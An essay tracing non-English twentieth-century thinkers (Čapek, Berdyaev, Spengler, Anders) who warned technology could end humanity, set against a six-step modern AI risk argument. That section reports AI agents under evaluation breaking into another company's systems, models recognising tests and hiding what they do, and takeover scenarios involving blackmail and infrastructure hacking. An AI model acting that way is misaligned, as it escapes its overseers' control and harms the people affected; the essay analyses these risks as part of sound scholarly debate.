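# Twentieth-century thinkers outside the English-speaking world who argued that technology could end humanity

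## Who were these thinkers, and what are they being compared with?

Between 1920 and the 1990s, writers, philosophers and scientists working in Czech, German, French, Polish, Swedish, Russian and Japanese argued that technology could end humanity. They worried about artificial workers in the 1920s, the atomic bomb after 1945 and computers from about 1950, and several worried about the whole technological system of modern life. Some of their colleagues thought the fear was baseless. Some of their arguments resemble those that many AI researchers now make about advanced AI, though those researchers rarely cite the earlier thinkers.

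In 1966, the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, using the name Olof Johannesson, published a history of computing presented as if written in the far future. Its narrator regards humanity as a stage that evolution had to pass through on the way to the computer.

Alfvén won the Nobel Prize in Physics four years later. Most of the other main figures were about as prominent in their own countries.

| Who | Country | Trade | Main text, and its claim in brief |
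|---|---|---|---|
| Karel Čapek (1890–1938) | Czechoslovakia | playwright, journalist | *R.U.R.* (1920): artificial workers wipe out the people who made them |
| Günther Anders (1902–1992) | Germany, later Austria | philosopher | *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956, 1980): people can make more than they can imagine or answer for |
| Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) | France | historian of law, lay theologian | *The Technological Society* (1954): efficient methods spread through every field of life and nobody steers them |
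| Hans Jonas (1903–1993) | Germany, later the United States | philosopher | *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979): humanity must go on existing, so nobody may gamble with it |
| Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) | Poland | novelist, essayist | *Summa Technologiae* (1964): people may come to rely on machines they cannot understand |
| Hannes Alfvén (1908–1995) | Sweden | physicist | *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966): people hand their affairs to computers and become optional |
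| Georg Henrik von Wright (1916–2003) | Finland, writing largely in Swedish | philosopher | *The Myth of Progress* (1993): nothing guarantees that technical progress is good for people |
| Andrei Sakharov (1921–1989) | Soviet Union | physicist | essay on progress and coexistence (1968): a divided humanity risks destroying itself |
| Nikita Moiseev (1917–2000) | Soviet Union | applied mathematician | work on nuclear winter (1980s): a nuclear war could wreck the climate for everyone |
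| Yukawa Hideki (1907–1981) | Japan | physicist | signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto (1955), a warning that nuclear war might end the human race |

China is a harder case. The journalist and reformer Liang Qichao (1873–1929) toured Europe after the First World War and came home writing that the dream of an all-powerful science had failed. He was attacking faith in science, but he did not predict human extinction.

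All of these people remain well known at home, and a few are well known everywhere. Čapek's play introduced the word "robot", and Lem has readers in dozens of languages. They are forgotten only in the sense that the literature on AI risk mostly leaves them out. The three documents compared here are a small sample, but each omits most of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, name three early thinkers on the loss of control over machines, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale harms from AI, give a slightly longer list that includes Čapek. Even Moynihan (2020), a historian of the subject, includes only Jonas from the table above in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*,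 and lists him under 1989, ten years after his book came out in German.

People usually trace AI risk ideas to four men who wrote in English. Samuel Butler, an English novelist then farming sheep in New Zealand, suggested in 1863 that machines were evolving and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably surpass their makers and that people should expect them to take control. Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), gave the problem its modern form in 1960. According to Critch and Russell, he thought the danger lay in how hard it is to ensure that the purpose people put into a machine matches what they actually prefer. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added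 in the mid-1960s that a sufficiently clever machine could design a cleverer one, and so on, until machines far surpassed people. All four are precursors, meaning that they stated an argument before later authors did, whether or not those authors learned it from them. The same definition applies to everyone in the table.

### What would count as the end of humanity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, according to Moynihan. It means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half of the definition covers many outcomes other than extinction. Older writers who announce "the end of man" may mean any of four things.

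They may mean human extinction. This is the easiest outcome to define and the only one that counts as existential on every reading.

They may mean the collapse of civilisation, in which cities, states and industries disappear but some people survive. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on whether the survivors can rebuild, which is a hard factual question. According to Moynihan, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane noted around 1930 that an advanced civilisation might not arise a second time.

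Or they may mean a permanent loss of freedom, in which people live on but no longer decide anything that matters. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) split this into two cases. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but their share of influence over the economy shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and energy even though the world looks wealthy by economic measures. The second case can lead to extinction, but Kulveit and colleagues also count the first as an enormous loss of human potential, even if humanity survives.

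The last possibility is that people lose what makes them human. They survive, and their political institutions may too, but they no longer have some capacity that the writer thinks essential, such as judgement, imagination or the ability to take responsibility. A population that had lost the wish to govern itself would not report a loss, so calling its condition a catastrophe requires a prior view of what human beings are for. Several of the European philosophers had such a view and cared about this outcome at least as much as about extinction.

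Treating the four as one makes an argument look stronger than it is, because evidence for a mild outcome gets counted as evidence for a terrible one. Anders's *The Obsolescence of Man* shows how easily this happens. Much of its first volume is about what machines and television do to people's inner lives, while the last essay in that volume is about the atomic bomb, which could kill everyone.

### The AI risk argument in six steps

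The argument that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity has no official version. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that they want to answer their critics but can find no standard text to answer. They think the nearest thing to one is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) lays out the book's reasoning. The six steps below combine the book with other statements, most of them from 2025 and 2026.

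1. People will build machines abler than themselves. "Abler" need not mean godlike. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a machine about as bright as a moderately gifted genius would still have large advantages, since it could copy itself at once (a human adult takes some twenty years), think faster and work without rest. On timing, Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that progress up to 2030 might plausibly stall, keep its pace or speed up dramatically.

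2. Race pressure keeps the building going despite warnings. Race pressure is the incentive to build a dangerous technology because a rival will build it otherwise. Kulveit and colleagues describe the commercial form: a firm that insists on strict human oversight loses business to a firm that lets AI decide. How binding such pressure is remains in dispute. AI companies say the race has trapped them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the safety report, rejected that before the UN Security Council in September 2026. Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, called the race a product of choices that the companies themselves had made.

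3. The machines' goals may not be ours, and we cannot reliably check. The usual name for such a mismatch between a system's goals and its makers' intentions is misalignment. Yudkowsky and Soares trace it to the way developers make these systems. Nobody writes the goals in. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and what drives the outputs is anyone's guess. Their comparison is with evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for finding calories, left us with a taste for sweetness, and so ended up with a species that manufactures sucralose. Bengio and colleagues give a small laboratory case. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Checking is difficult because current models now regularly recognise a test as a test. In the summer of 2026,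 AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concluded that present training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and to hide what they do.

4. Machines could take power, or people could hand it to them gradually. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version an AI gets money, persuades or blackmails people, and breaks into the systems that run infrastructure. It need bear no grudge: people destroy the orangutan's forest because they want the land. In the version of Kulveit and colleagues nothing so dramatic has to happen. Economies and states serve people tolerably well, they argue, because they need people's work. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its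 citizens, and each institution that drops its human staff puts pressure on the next. They call this gradual disempowerment, meaning a loss of human control by small steps as machines take over the work and decisions through which people had influence. A critic of such accounts, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), notes that they share an assumption: AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their hold.

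5. Nobody can undo the loss. Terrible regimes have fallen before, so this step needs a reason why machine rule would be different. Kulveit and colleagues supply one. Every past system, however cruel, relied on human beings and tended to collapse if it could not keep them alive, and a system that runs without them has no such limit. Critch and Russell reach a similar place by way of a story about automated companies that trade mainly with one another. By the time people see the harm, they depend on those companies for basic needs, and even a successful shutdown brings decades of hardship.

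6. Losing the human future is a very great loss. This is a judgement of value, and no experiment bears on it. Most people grant it without discussion. Jonas thought it needed a book.

Experts disagree about the argument as a whole. Bengio and colleagues report that some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not take the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

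The argument also needs all six of its steps to hold. Someone who gave each step a 90% chance, and treated the steps as independent, would give all six only about a 53% chance. The steps are not independent, because competitors in a hurry both build faster and check less. Separating the steps helps in comparing the older thinkers, since a writer can firmly believe one without ever having heard of the others. Ellul, for example, writes a great deal about why nobody stops and hardly anything about machines with goals.

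### Huzar's end of the world, 1855

The fear that technology could end humanity is older than the twentieth century. Moynihan credits the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky with being the first to speculate, in 1844, that humanity might destroy itself. In 1855, the Parisian lawyer Eugène Huzar developed the idea into a theory in *La Fin du monde par la science* ("The End of the World through Science").

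Huzar dated his conversion to a lecture on the compression of gases, where the apparatus burst and killed the demonstrator in front of the audience. Dickens's magazine *Household Words* described the scene in a mocking notice, which Dickens Journals Online reproduces. *Beck Back in the 19th Century* (Fressoz, 2007) reconstructs the argument he built on it, which is more careful than that origin suggests. Huzar thought progress was unstoppable and in most respects welcome, and he expected it to accelerate. But he argued that experimenters learn what an action does only after performing it. As actions grow more powerful, their unforeseen consequences grow too, while the Earth stays the same size, so one of those consequences will eventually be fatal.

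Huzar's candidates ranged from billions of tons of carbon dioxide out of factories and steamships, which looks rather good now, to a shift in the Earth's axis caused by digging up coal, which does not. His favourite was a substance, not yet invented, that would set water on fire. Since nobody could rule such things out, he wanted scientists to prove a canal or a mine harmless before anyone dug it, and he proposed a world council to grant the permits. Ben Stemper, in NiCHE's *A Degrowth Theorist in the Nineteenth Century?*, stresses that Huzar expected this council only to delay the end. (By 1870 he had made a small fortune by investing in projects of the kind he had denounced, the Suez Canal among them.)

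Fressoz found that every major French periodical reviewed the book, and it had gone through three editions by 1865. Historians later forgot Huzar almost completely.

Huzar anticipated much of the modern argument. He clearly held that warnings do not stop people from building a technology, and he saw that they cannot check in advance what they are unleashing. He only partly anticipated the idea that the loss would be permanent. He believed that earlier civilisations had risen, overreached and perished, and that the cycle would go on for ever. His catastrophe therefore kills this humanity but leaves room for another, while an existential catastrophe would allow no new beginning.

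The *Household Words* reviewer had a different complaint, also preserved by Dickens Journals Online, that Huzar did not know what the great catastrophe would be. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the same objection with chess. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat them without being able to name a single move it will play. That reply works because a chess program is an opponent. Huzar could not have used it, because his coal and canals have no aims and do harm only because nobody foresaw their effects.

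## Did anyone before the atomic bomb argue that machines could replace humanity?

Karel Čapek did, in a 1920 play and again in a 1936 novel that had animals in place of machines. Nikolai Berdyaev, a Russian philosopher in exile in Paris, did so in a 1933 essay. Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*, is better known than Berdyaev for predicting technological doom, but he expected only one civilisation to end. Between them, the three men had seen poison gas, assembly lines and mass unemployment, though none had seen a computer.

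### From cheap labour to extermination: *R.U.R.*

In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the company Rossum's Universal Robots makes workers out of artificial living matter, mixing it in vats and spinning nerves and veins on a mill. The robots look like people, and today they would count as androids, as robot100.cz points out. Old Rossum, who discovered the material, wanted to build a real human being to show that nobody needed God. After ten years he had one that lived for three days. His nephew, an engineer, wanted to make the best worker instead. He decided that this was the cheapest one, meaning the one with the fewest needs, and removed from the design whatever did not contribute to work. In the Czech text, posters in the director's office urge manufacturers to order robots if they want to make their products cheaper.

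Busman, the commercial director, says a robot cost ten thousand dollars fifteen years earlier and now costs 120, clothes included, a fall of about a quarter every year. It does the work of two and a half people for three quarters of a cent an hour. Factories have to buy robots to avoid bankruptcy, and then they dismiss their workers. Busman and his fellow managers know this but think the benefits outweigh the harm. Domin, the managing director, expects that within ten years robots will produce so much that everything will be free, and people will live only to perfect themselves. He concedes that some terrible things may happen first.

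Over the next ten years, workers rise up and smash robots, other people arm the robots for self-defense, and the robots kill a great many of the workers. Governments then turn robots into soldiers. At the end of the decade, Domin's wife, Helena, reads in a week-old newspaper that robot troops in the Balkans have massacred more than seven hundred thousand people, and she notices that a human commander gave the order. She also reads that another week has passed without a single birth.

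The plot is least clear about why births stop. A reviewer in the *Los Angeles Review of Books* writes in *Prove You're Not a Robot* that it happens "for unknown reasons, but somehow appropriately." Gall, the company's physiologist, admits that scientists do not understand it, then suggests that children have stopped coming because the world no longer needs people. Alquist, the builder, blames idleness, saying that people with no work, no pain and nobody to look after have no use for children.

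In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, Helena asks Gall whether anybody is trying to stop production. He replies that people would lynch anyone who called for it, because robots make life easier. Without new robots, he says, people would have to go back to where they were before, if it is not already too late. Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's English stage version (1923) makes the politics more explicit. In it, Gall adds that universities are petitioning for limits, the shareholders refuse, and governments are demanding more robots to strengthen their armies. David Wyllie's fuller translation lacks those lines in the same scene, but they fit the rest of the plot.

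Meanwhile, the robots have formed a union in Le Havre. In a leaflet, the union orders the robots of the world to kill every man and woman, keep the factories, railways and mines, and then return to work. It argues that robots are stronger and more intelligent than people, who live off them as parasites. Domin asks, "Who the hell taught them to use phrases like that?", presumably because the leaflet echoes the *Communist Manifesto*. A year later, search parties cannot find anyone alive except Alquist, whom the robots spared because he works with his hands.

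The managers had safety plans. Robots cannot reproduce, and the recipe for making them exists only in old Rossum's manuscript, so Domin plans to stop production, sail away with the manuscript and dictate terms within a month. When he thinks the revolt has failed, he also announces that every country will get its own factory, making robots with their own colour and language. People will train each kind to hate the others so that robots can never again unite.

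The manuscript plan fails mainly because of human decisions. Helena burned both copies that morning, hoping to end production and bring back children. Before anyone finds out, the besieged managers vote on whether to sell. Domin warns them that whoever holds the secret will be master of the world and that mankind would never regain control, but three of them vote to sell to save the thirty-odd people on the island. This is probably the shrewdest scene in the play, because it shows that the safeguard depended on frightened people turning down an offer to spare their lives.

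Čapek comes closest to a theory of why this happened when the managers, waiting to die, argue about whose fault it was. Gall confesses that he altered some robots at Helena's request to make them more like people. Mostly he raised their irritability, and they turned out to hate everyone. He altered only a few hundred, and Busman calculates that this is one for every million ordinary robots, too few to matter. Busman blames the total number of robots. Once they were stronger than people, he says, the end was bound to come. Demand determined that number, whatever the managers told each other about progress, and every greedy little order "added its own pebble to the avalanche".

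Busman's arithmetic is weaker than it sounds, because a few hundred altered robots could be enough if millions of others follow their orders. The plot summary at the front of the 1923 text explains the revolt this way. Radius, who leads the attack, is one of the altered robots. He has a bigger brain than any human being and has told Helena, "I wish to be the master of people." Demand explains why robots came to outnumber people by at least a thousand to one and why everyone depended on them, but not why the robots wanted people dead. Čapek explains that through Gall's experiment and Domin's remark that nobody could hate man as much as man.

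One change to the robots did have a commercial motive. The company was developing pain nerves because robots that felt nothing broke their fingers in the machinery, and repairs cost money. In the stage version, Gall later tells the robot Radius that he will go to the stamping mill, where the company grinds up faulty robots, and hears Radius's heart flutter. The company had wanted only to protect its stock, but Radius now fears being destroyed.

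A secular reader will find it hardest to accept that people stop having children. Čapek gives no mechanism, and his characters offer only moral explanations. Helena's old nurse calls the sterility God's punishment, and Gall calls it the result of an offence against Nature. Birth rates do tend to fall as countries grow richer, though nowhere to zero. The link between the robots and the sterility matters because sterility would end humanity even without a revolt. Domin pleads for another hundred years to perfect mankind, but with no births almost nobody would be left by then. The massacre doesn't depend on the sterility, though, because people would still have handed their work and their wars to something stronger than themselves.

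Čapek might have found this analysis beside the point. After Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton publicly discussed the play in London, he replied in the *Saturday Review* that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", a line quoted on Seton Hill University's *RUR* page. He also described the play as partly a comedy of science, in which a product of the human brain escapes human control, and partly a comedy of truth, in which Domin, Alquist and the others are all right in their own way. So he was not forecasting a robot uprising. But the most convincing part of the argument, its account of why nobody stops, is about men, so this weakens it less than one might expect.

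### Arming a rival species: *War with the Newts*

Čapek returned to the plot in *War with the Newts* (1936), replacing the artificial workers with large, intelligent newts and moving much of the blame from companies to governments. A sea captain finds the newts near Sumatra and gives them knives to fight off sharks, in return for pearls. After his death a syndicate sells them around the world as underwater labourers, and they multiply.

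Then the countries with coastlines start to arm their newts. No government particularly wants an armed rival species living offshore, but each fears its neighbours more than it fears the newts, and a state that held back would leave its coast open to another state's newts. Čapek shows race pressure in its military form, where every step is prudent for the state that takes it but ruinous for all of them together. An anonymous pamphleteer who signs himself X unsuccessfully implores governments to stop supplying the newts and to unite against them.

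The newts eventually run out of shallow water. They bear people no particular grudge, but their leader announces over the radio that they must break up the continents to make more coast, and asks people to keep supplying the explosives. People are still supplying them when a fifth of Europe is under water. At a peace conference, the newts send human lawyers to represent them, and the great powers consider letting the newts flood central China in exchange for a guarantee of European shores.

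Čapek's *War with the Newts* leaves open whether humanity will end. In the last chapter, the author argues with himself about whether he could still save mankind. He supposes that the newts might split into nations and destroy each other, while a few people survive in the mountains and start again. Asked what happens after that, he says he does not know. When critics called the book a utopian novel, Čapek objected that he had written about the present. The leader of the newts turns out to be a human who had been a sergeant-major in the World War, and few readers in Prague in 1936 can have missed the allusion to Hitler.

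The argument relies on ordinary politics, so it needs no religious or metaphysical premise. It does assume that governments will fail to agree even when all of them can see the danger. The record on poison gas offers evidence both for and against this. Most powers had signed a ban on its use in 1925, and the main European armies did not use it against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, but they still manufactured it in large quantities. A stockpile of shells is tolerable, but the newts in Čapek's story breed and make plans, so stockpiling them is already the catastrophe.

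### Organism and organisation: Berdyaev's "Man and Machine"

Berdyaev (1874–1948) was a Marxist before he became a Christian philosopher, and the Soviet government expelled him in 1922. He published *Man and Machine* in May 1933 in *Put'* ("The Path"), the journal he edited in Paris. In *Reading Nikolai Berdyaev's 'Man and Machine'*, Trimble (2023), its most recent translator, calls it popular philosophy that responds mainly to whatever books were on the editor's desk, with clunky repetitions that show haste. The essay is repetitive, but its argument is fairly tight.

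Berdyaev's argument rests on a distinction between an organism and an organisation. An organism is born and grows. It exists as a whole before it has parts, and its purpose lies within it, whether God or nature put it there. People assemble an organisation out of parts and give it whatever purpose it has. Berdyaev's example is a clock, which behaves purposefully, but only for the purpose of the person who made it or wound it up.

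Berdyaev says that although an organised mechanism depends on its organiser, it has an inertia of its own that "can act upon, and even enslave, the organiser". He never defines this inertia, so the reader has to infer its meaning from his examples. Technology can only be a means, but means take up so much of life that people forget the ends they were meant to serve. Firms rationalise production to save labour, and the irrational result is mass unemployment. Taylorism, the American system of management that breaks work down into timed movements, turns the worker into an improved machine. Nobody can simply stop this process, because the new masses of people demand new forms of organisation.

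Berdyaev summarizes this in a short dialogue. Humanity tells its machines that it needs them to make life easier. The machine answers, "You can disappear," because it does not need humanity and can do everything without it.

Later in the essay he describes what that would look like, and calls it "non-existence in technical perfection". Perfect machines run the world at maximum output. The last people turn into machines and then vanish, because breathing and the circulation of blood are a useless hindrance. Factories go on producing goods at great speed, cars and aeroplanes go on moving, and the wireless carries music and the speeches of the dead around an empty planet. He describes this as a ghoulish vision that sometimes comes to mind, and he thinks people can still prevent it.

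Berdyaev's other, more practical warning is about weapons. He notes that inventors have found it easier to make gases that kill millions than to cure cancer or tuberculosis. The new weapons can destroy large cities and endanger culture itself, which the old cannons and sabres could not. Soon, he warns, a few people who possess the technical secrets may be able to hold all of humanity hostage, a danger he credits the French historian Ernest Renan with foreseeing in the previous century. Everything would then depend on the moral state of the people who held that power.

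Despite all this, Berdyaev is not against machines. He finds it undignified to blame the machine for everything, as people wounded by the machine age like to do, because people made the machines and are guilty of the power that machines have over them. He does not want to return to the past either. He remarks that those who refuse the aeroplane still take the train, and that the old rural life they miss rested on serfdom and the exploitation of animals, so the charming past they imagine never existed. He believes that technology will last as long as humanity does, and that people must subordinate it to the spirit, which the human spirit can manage only in union with God.

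Berdyaev's claim that machines dictate their own laws and do not obey is in tension with his claim that the fault lies wholly with people. The two are compatible if the inertia comes from the arrangements people make around machines. Once a firm, an army and a city all depend on a technology, everyone involved has a reason to keep it running, whether or not machines want anything. The result would resemble gradual disempowerment. Berdyaev's own explanation is ultimately spiritual, since he treats the rule of the machine as a projection of something that has already gone wrong in people's souls.

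A reader who doesn't share Berdyaev's religion can still accept his warning about hostages, which requires only that destructive power should grow and that a few people should be able to keep it to themselves. Such a reader can also accept what he says about inertia, at least in the version about dependence. His idea of an empty planet is harder to defend, because he describes no process that leads from people who behave like machines to no people at all. For most of the essay he fears a different loss, that a new being will replace the human person while everybody goes on living. He counts this as extermination because he thinks the image of God in us is what makes us human. A reader who disagrees needs another account of what has been lost.

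The most troublesome part of Berdyaev's argument is his proposed rescue, which depends on God. He says outright that the human spirit will fail if it relies on itself alone. An unbeliever might substitute laws or shared values for God, but Berdyaev's reason for doubting self-reliance would apply to those too, since the machine age is reshaping the people who write the laws. Without the theology, his diagnosis is bleaker than he intended.

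But he did not think the outcome was settled. He admired Nikolai Fedorov largely for reading the prophecies of the Apocalypse as conditional, so that they come true if people fail to act. Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian thinker, wanted humanity to use science to abolish death and bring back the dead.

### Spengler's narrower ending

Čapek caricatured Spengler in *War with the Newts* as a philosopher from Königsberg who writes a solemn treatise on the downfall of mankind. Berdyaev took Spengler more seriously. Trimble thinks Spengler's short book *Man and Technics* (1931) probably prompted Berdyaev's essay, and finds some of the essay's themes in the book, such as the master of the world becoming the slave of the machine.

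Spengler used "technique" to mean the tactics of any living thing in its struggle with the world, so for him it is much older than machines. A lion stalking a gazelle uses technique, and he saw man as a beast of prey with hands and tools. He thought machine industry came from the unlimited urge to master nature in "Faustian" culture, his term for the culture of western Europe since about the year 1000. By 1931 he thought he could see its end. In his view, the most gifted young people were turning away from engineering, forests were disappearing, and changes in climate threatened farming. Above all, Europeans had taught their industrial methods to the rest of the world, which would now undersell them. Spengler described this teaching in openly racial terms and regarded it as treason.

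Spengler ends the book by predicting the collapse of one civilisation among several, which is far short of human extinction. Machine technology dies with the culture that produced it, the railways and steamships meet the same fate as the Roman roads, and the giant cities lie in ruins like Babylon. Other peoples survive, but Spengler expects them to abandon the machines, because technology was only ever a weapon against the West to them and met no inner need. Trimble's summary, in which the book predicts that Faustian man will inevitably destroy the world, is therefore broader than Spengler's conclusion.

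Spengler's premises are secular but hard to accept. He thinks fate drives the process. In his view, cultures grow old and die as plants do, and the machine belongs to the old age of Western culture. He supports this with analogies between civilisations and gives no mechanism that anyone could check. He could have checked his claim about inner need, and the evidence goes against it. Japan was already building its own battleships and aircraft when he wrote, and Japan, South Korea and China have since kept the machines and improved on them.

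The book also gives readers who accept its theory no reason to look for an alternative. Spengler writes that optimism is cowardice, and his model of conduct is the Roman sentry at Pompeii who died at his post because nobody had relieved him. Trimble contrasts this fatalism with the view of Berdyaev, who held that there is always a choice.

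## Why might people fail to grasp a danger they built themselves?

The governments in Čapek's *War with the Newts* know what they are arming, but Günther Anders thought that people in the atomic age could not properly see the danger. They had built a bomb that might kill everyone, yet they could not imagine what it would do or feel anything proportionate about it. He called this "apocalypse blindness" and thought the politicians and generals in charge of the bomb had it as badly as anyone.

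### A long silence about Hiroshima

Anders (1902–1992) was the son of William Stern, the psychologist who devised the intelligence quotient. He took his doctorate under the philosopher Edmund Husserl, studied with Martin Heidegger and married a fellow student, Hannah Arendt. In 1933 he fled from the Nazis to Paris, and three years later he went on to the United States, where he lived on odd jobs, one of them in a Hollywood costume factory. He later admitted that without that job he could not have worked out his philosophy of technology, as van Munster and Sylvest (2019) report in *Appetite for destruction*. He settled in Vienna in 1950 and divided his time between writing and campaigning against nuclear weapons. (*Anders* is German for "different". He supposedly took the name after an editor told him he needed a different one.)

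Günther Anders heard about Hiroshima on the radio but could not write about it for years, according to his 1982 account, which the blog Aphelis reproduces. His first attempt, in 1952 or 1953, was little more than a confession that he could not picture what "we" had made. A few days later he decided that this inability was itself the danger, because it made another Hiroshima likely. His theory therefore began with his own difficulty, and he had to assume that everyone else shared it.

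Günther Anders set out his explanation in the last essay of *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), which was not fully translated into English until 2025. He condensed it for a newspaper in 1957 and visited Hiroshima in 1958. In February 1959 he gave students in West Berlin a set of theses, which a Mexican journal has reprinted as *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (2019). The second volume of *The Obsolescence of Man* appeared in 1980.

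### The Promethean gap

In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), Anders argued that technology now lets people build things they cannot picture. People had previously assumed that imagination runs ahead of reality, as when a utopian can picture a perfect city but cannot build it. Anders used the term "Promethean gap", after the Titan who stole fire for mankind, for the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel and take responsibility for.

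People can make things without any obvious upper limit, since machines make more machines, but their imagination is limited. We can perhaps picture a few deaths, but hardly a city's worth. Extinction is even harder to picture, because when a friend dies we imagine the world without him, but if everyone dies there is no human world left in which to notice the absence. Anders thought that imagining this total absence was beyond our natural powers, although we had become able to cause it.

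Günther Anders thought that feeling has a narrower range than imagination. A person could repent of one killing, he argued, but not of many more. Responsibility fails last, because it depends on both imagination and feeling. Someone who can neither picture what they did nor feel anything about it has little to stop them from doing it again. Anders concluded that the larger an action's possible effect, the less holds people back from it.

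Günther Anders called an effect "supraliminal" when it is too large to set off any reaction, by contrast with a subliminal stimulus, which is too small to notice. This failure to react has little to do with ignorance. A general may know the expected casualties to the nearest thousand and still not react, because the number does not affect him as a single body in the road would.

Immanuel Kant thought a similar failure could leave us pleased with ourselves, because even when a storm or a mountain range overwhelms our senses, reason can still think of the infinite. Ursitti (2022) explains in *From Genus Mortalium to Mortal Genus* that Anders rejected this consolation in the case of the bomb, because we made it ourselves and our inability to take it in leaves us free to commit the crime.

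By 1980 Anders had found the same gap in areas unrelated to killing. In *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II*, he complained that computers could process far more data than anyone could use, and that industry could make more goods than people could need. These problems are much milder than killing, since unwanted goods waste money. Using the word "gap" for both makes the theory look broader than the evidence for it.

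### One death and a hundred million

Anders used numbers to illustrate the gap between what people can do and what they can imagine or regret. He wrote that we can repent of one murder and may be able to imagine ten, but that destroying a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever".

Suppose we take his figures literally, and a person can imagine ten deaths and repent of one. If a bomb kills 100,000 people, that person can imagine one in every 10,000 of the deaths and repent of one in 100,000. If a war kills 100 million, those shares fall to one in ten million and one in 100 million. The war kills a thousand times as many people as the bomb, but the person feels no difference, because they can still imagine only ten deaths and repent of only one.

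A less extreme model comes from research on brightness and loudness, where sensation tends to grow much more slowly than the stimulus. If one death produces one unit of distress, and distress rises by one unit each time the number of deaths multiplies by ten, then 100,000 deaths produce six units and 100 million produce nine. On this model, people do feel the difference between the two death tolls, but far too weakly, because the extra 99.9 million deaths add only three times as much distress as the first death did.

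Anders offered no evidence for his figures and can hardly have meant them as measurements. Psychologists and economists have since tested a related question, how much people's concern grows with the number of victims. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. They barely varied, as Anders's figures would imply, but participants also read in the questionnaire that even the largest number was a tiny share of all the birds, which may have narrowed the differences.

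In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People required eleven times as many lives to be saved for the same money, apparently because they paid more attention to the share of victims saved than to the number.

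The experiment closest to Anders's contrast is by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*. They paid people $5 to fill in a questionnaire, then invited them to give some of the money to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story seemed to make it less moving.

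This result is shaky. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman tried versions of the experiment on about a thousand people, using imaginary donations, and found no difference between one victim and many (*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, 2023). I would put more weight on the finding that concern grows much more slowly than the number of victims. None of these experiments tests remorse for something one has done oneself.

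Comparison also helps. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found in *The Singularity of Identified Victims in Separate and Joint Evaluations* (2005) that people gave more to one sick child than to a group of eight when they saw only one appeal, but favoured the group when they saw both.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They asked which step was worse, from the first to the second or from the second to the third. Fewer than a quarter chose the step from 80% to everyone. When the researchers added a sentence saying that humanity would otherwise have a long and very good future, a large majority chose it. This is a difficulty for Anders, who thought such a change would take a violent effort of the imagination, although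 choosing an answer on a questionnaire is easier than being afraid.

### Work that nobody experiences as a deed

The limits of feeling cannot fully explain this failure. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000. That is roughly one death per worker, which is within the limit Anders set for remorse, yet hardly any of the workers seem to have felt remorse for even one death.

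Anders explained this failure by the division of labour. People in a large organisation take part in what it does without treating the result as theirs, an idea Ursitti calls "mediality". A factory worker is responsible for doing the job well, but not for the purpose of the product. Anders argued that working had in this way replaced acting, and that pressing buttons was now replacing working. Pressing one button may start a chain of others that ends in millions of deaths, yet the person who pressed it feels neither effort nor guilt. Attackers don't even need to hate anyone, because the suffering happens somewhere other than where they act.

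Günther Anders saw the same pattern in the staff of the Nazi death camps, who told their judges that they had only done a job. He knew that Auschwitz and Hiroshima differed, but both, as Pollman puts it in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, involved a technology that depended on divided labour. The comparison is weaker for the camp guards, many of whom stood within sight of the people they killed.

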